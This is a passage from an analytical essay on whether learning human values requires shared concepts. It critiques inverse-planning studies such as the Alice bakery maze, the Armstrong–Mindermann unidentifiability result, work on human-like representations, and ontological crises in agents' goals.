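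In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse errors in the inferred reward itself. They find that even a slightly wrong transition function can make those errors very large.

An observer with the wrong idea of how a person plans may not find a reward that describes her behaviour well. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, tested this in a simple driving game. They simulated a driver who tended to ignore ice, then gave an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) method the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The best-fitting IRL driver crossed one, largely avoided the other and sometimes failed to reach its destination. The method could add only a few kinds of bonus,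 so a more complicated reward might have fitted better, but it would have been a strange description of someone who simply hadn't thought about the ice.

### How people did on the same task

Rane and colleagues showed the paths from all four scenarios to 100 people. For each scenario, participants said whether the walker had realized that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred pink to yellow. In the hard scenario, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink, while 98% or 99% got the preference right in each of the other three.

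Guessing would give a score of 50%, so people clearly did better than chance in the hard scenario. But if everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, a score of 70% would mean that only about 40% had worked it out.

The researchers also report that people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the reward-only model's. These correlations come from four scenarios and add almost nothing to the percentages. A model that was completely certain and always right would correlate with people's answers at 0.97, and one that was equally certain but wrong in the hard scenario would correlate at 0.76. The gap between the two correlations therefore mostly reflects which model got the hard scenario right.

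The instructions helped participants a lot by saying that notches were hard to see, that some people might not pay attention to them, and that everyone would choose their preferred colour if they thought they could reach it. The study is good evidence that many people can reason about what someone else has overlooked once they know what it might be, but it doesn't show that they would have thought of it themselves.

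### Missing information or a missing concept?

If someone told Alice that a particular building was unlocked, she would walk through it and get her pastry. She already knows what an unlocked building is and that she can walk through one, so she lacks only a fact about this building. Most of Rane and colleagues' other examples are similar. A driver who merges into a car in his blind spot has the concept of a car, and a shopper who overpays would understand if someone told her there was a cheaper option.

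Someone who has never come across a bike lane may see the painted line clearly and still not expect bicycles there, and telling her "that's a bike lane" might not help much.

The theory of construals wasn't designed for this kind of difference. In Ho and colleagues' version, a construal selects from causes and effects already available to the planner and keeps the full task's situations, actions and utilities, so it can leave out a couch but can't divide the room into different objects.

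Children's counting suggests a harder case. Suppose a boy wants as many biscuits as he can get and has to choose between two whole ones and one broken into three. If he counts each piece as a biscuit, as many young children do with shoes, he will take the broken one. An adult who assumes he counts as she does may conclude that he likes broken biscuits. To correct this, she has to count what is on the plate differently, rather than leave details out of her own picture of it.

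Other researchers have described much the same inference problem without mentioning concepts. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat people's mistakes as the result of wrong beliefs about how their actions affect the world. Banerjee and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Alice paper, call them attentional biases. In all three cases the observer assumes that the person planned well with an inaccurate or incomplete model. We can't tell from the success of such methods whether the person had a different concept, had a false belief or was paying attention to something else. Davidson would add that there is no sharp line between having a different concept and having a false belief.

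### Does the observer have to share Alice's concepts?

An observer that didn't know notches existed would judge Alice's preference even better than the joint observer. It would assume that she couldn't reach pink in two of the mazes, so it would use only the table rows in which she doesn't know about notches and give a 95% probability that she prefers pink. This observer shares Alice's construal, but it couldn't help her get to the bakery. The joint observer is slightly less sure of what she wants but much more useful, because it knows about the notches and considers that she may not.

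So the example supports a different requirement from the one in the title. An observer has to be able to represent how the other person sees the situation, but doesn't have to see it that way itself. A parent can understand that a child chose the broken biscuit because it was in more pieces, without judging biscuits that way too.

"Prerequisite" is also too strong for these results, since the reward-only model inferred the right preference in three of the four scenarios. Rane and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion, where they say that value alignment may often be impossible without concept alignment. This claim is easier to defend, especially where a person's mistakes affect what she chooses.

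The observer could avoid some of this trouble by asking Alice what she wants. She would say that she prefers the bakery, and it wouldn't matter that she missed the notches. The observer would no longer have to guess her construal, but would still rely on shared concepts to understand what she means by "bakery".

### Somebody has to supply the possibilities

The researchers supplied the only two construals in the joint model. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would not be enough.

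Adding a third construal to the list can undo the result. In this one, Alice knows about the notches but wrongly believes that yellow is closed off in the third maze. Her paths are exactly what one would expect if she preferred yellow and had that false belief. If all three construals are equally likely beforehand, the probability that she prefers pink falls from about 90% to 48%.

The observer can't tell from these three paths whether the new construal is contrived, so it needs some prior idea of which mistakes people tend to make. Reddy and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs about how a system worked, because several sets of beliefs often explained the same behaviour. They reduced the ambiguity by watching people do several tasks with known goals and by assuming that people's beliefs were fairly close to the truth. They report that learning the right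 beliefs was usually too difficult without known goals.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result. They divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Alice may want pastry and miss some doors, want nothing and just happen to walk as she does, or want to avoid pastry and always do the opposite of what would serve her. All three descriptions predict the same walks.

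Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description doesn't help, because the absurd descriptions are among the simplest and a sensible account of a person's biases and wishes is more complicated. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that it can't get from behaviour alone. Rane and colleagues' method relies on such an assumption, namely that Alice pursues what she wants fairly well given what she has noticed. The theorem still applies to their method, but the method shows how much an observer can infer with a few reasonable assumptions.

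Later work has relaxed only some of the simplifications. Banerjee and colleagues recovered the attentional biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes based on real recordings, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. But they supplied the reward and the list of possible biases, and no human drivers took part. Their method also assumes that a driver's construal stays the same throughout each drive. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) presents evidence that people build their simplified picture while they imagine what will happen. If so, Alice might notice a notch halfway through her walk, and an observer would have to allow for that.

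### Do human-like representations help a model to learn values?

An AI system could also get feedback directly, by trying actions and finding out how much people approve. Then it matters which actions the system treats as similar. If a person objects when a robot steals candy, the robot should become less willing to steal a wallet, but no less willing to buy candy.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether judging similarity as people do helps a program learn human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and people rated the actions on ten scales, including morality, honesty and fairness. A simple learning program repeatedly chose among 25 of the actions and got a score based on people's ratings. It estimated each action's value partly from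 the scores of similar actions, using similarities from one of a range of language models. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The more closely a language model's similarities correlated with people's, the better the program tended to do in both phases, and the fewer immoral actions it chose. But on the scale for how difficult an action is, a closer match had no clear benefit for unfamiliar actions. The researchers suggest this is because difficulty varies too much from person to person. In a control task, the program had to learn how many characters each description contained. Human-like similarities weren't the best for that, so they don't help with every task.

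This is useful evidence that alignment is "helpful (although not sufficient)", as Wynn and colleagues put it, but not that it is a "prerequisite". In their simulations, a program that used badly matched similarities did worse than one that ignored similarity and judged each action separately. If there are few enough actions, a system can learn which ones people approve of without any concept that groups them. It needs such concepts once it has to choose actions that nobody has rated.

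The study's measure of alignment is also a form of RSA, so it has the same weaknesses we saw with the dots. A language model could put "steal candy" near "steal a wallet" because both contain the word "steal", and it might then also classify "steal the show" as wrong. The actions came from one category of one dataset, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the study can't show how far the benefit extends.

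*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports that models with either high or low alignment learned better from a few examples than models in between. Making a poorly aligned model somewhat more human-like could therefore make it worse at learning from a few examples until its alignment increases further.

### Preferences about things the AI doesn't represent

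People can communicate only some of what they value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) uses the term *value generalization problem* for working out the rest. The paper describes this problem as hard because human values depend heavily on context and don't seem to follow from a few principles.

A system's concepts affect how it predicts someone's preferences in new situations. Suppose it has learned that Alice prefers the bakery to the fast-food restaurant, and a chain opens a bakery next door. Her opinion of the new bakery depends on whether she likes small businesses, fresh pastry or short queues. A system that represented only locations might have recorded a preference for a particular street corner. It would predict her walks correctly while the bakery stayed there, but not if the bakery moved.

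In that case the system has no concept that corresponds to what Alice cares about. Every reward it can consider is wrong, and more data will only lead it to the least bad one. The worry with the chess networks was the opposite, that a machine may have concepts people lack.

A system could also lose a counterpart it once had. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a system uses to model the world. De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that a system's goal may be stated in terms of its ontology, so the goal may no longer be well defined if the system replaces that ontology. He called this an *ontological crisis* and argued that such systems need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

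A system might have the goal of keeping seven cups on a shelf, then switch to a model of the world that contains only molecules. The new model doesn't represent cups, so the system needs a rule for which arrangements of molecules count as a cup. Many rules would give the same answer for the cups now on the shelf. They could give different answers for a cup without a handle, or for an odd arrangement that is easier to maintain but that nobody would drink from.

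We have some reason to hope that capable systems will represent human concepts anyway. People's concepts affect what they do, so a system that predicts people well has to represent those concepts in some form. To predict which vessels Ann will pack when someone asks her for every cup, it needs a rough estimate of where she draws the line between cups and bowls.

But a system can accurately represent how Ann classifies vessels and still pursue a goal that ignores it, just as the joint observer knows what Alice overlooks without overlooking it. Designers would have to find that representation in the system and connect it to the goal. They would also need to check the result on vessels that Ann has never had to classify, where good predictions of her past behaviour help little.
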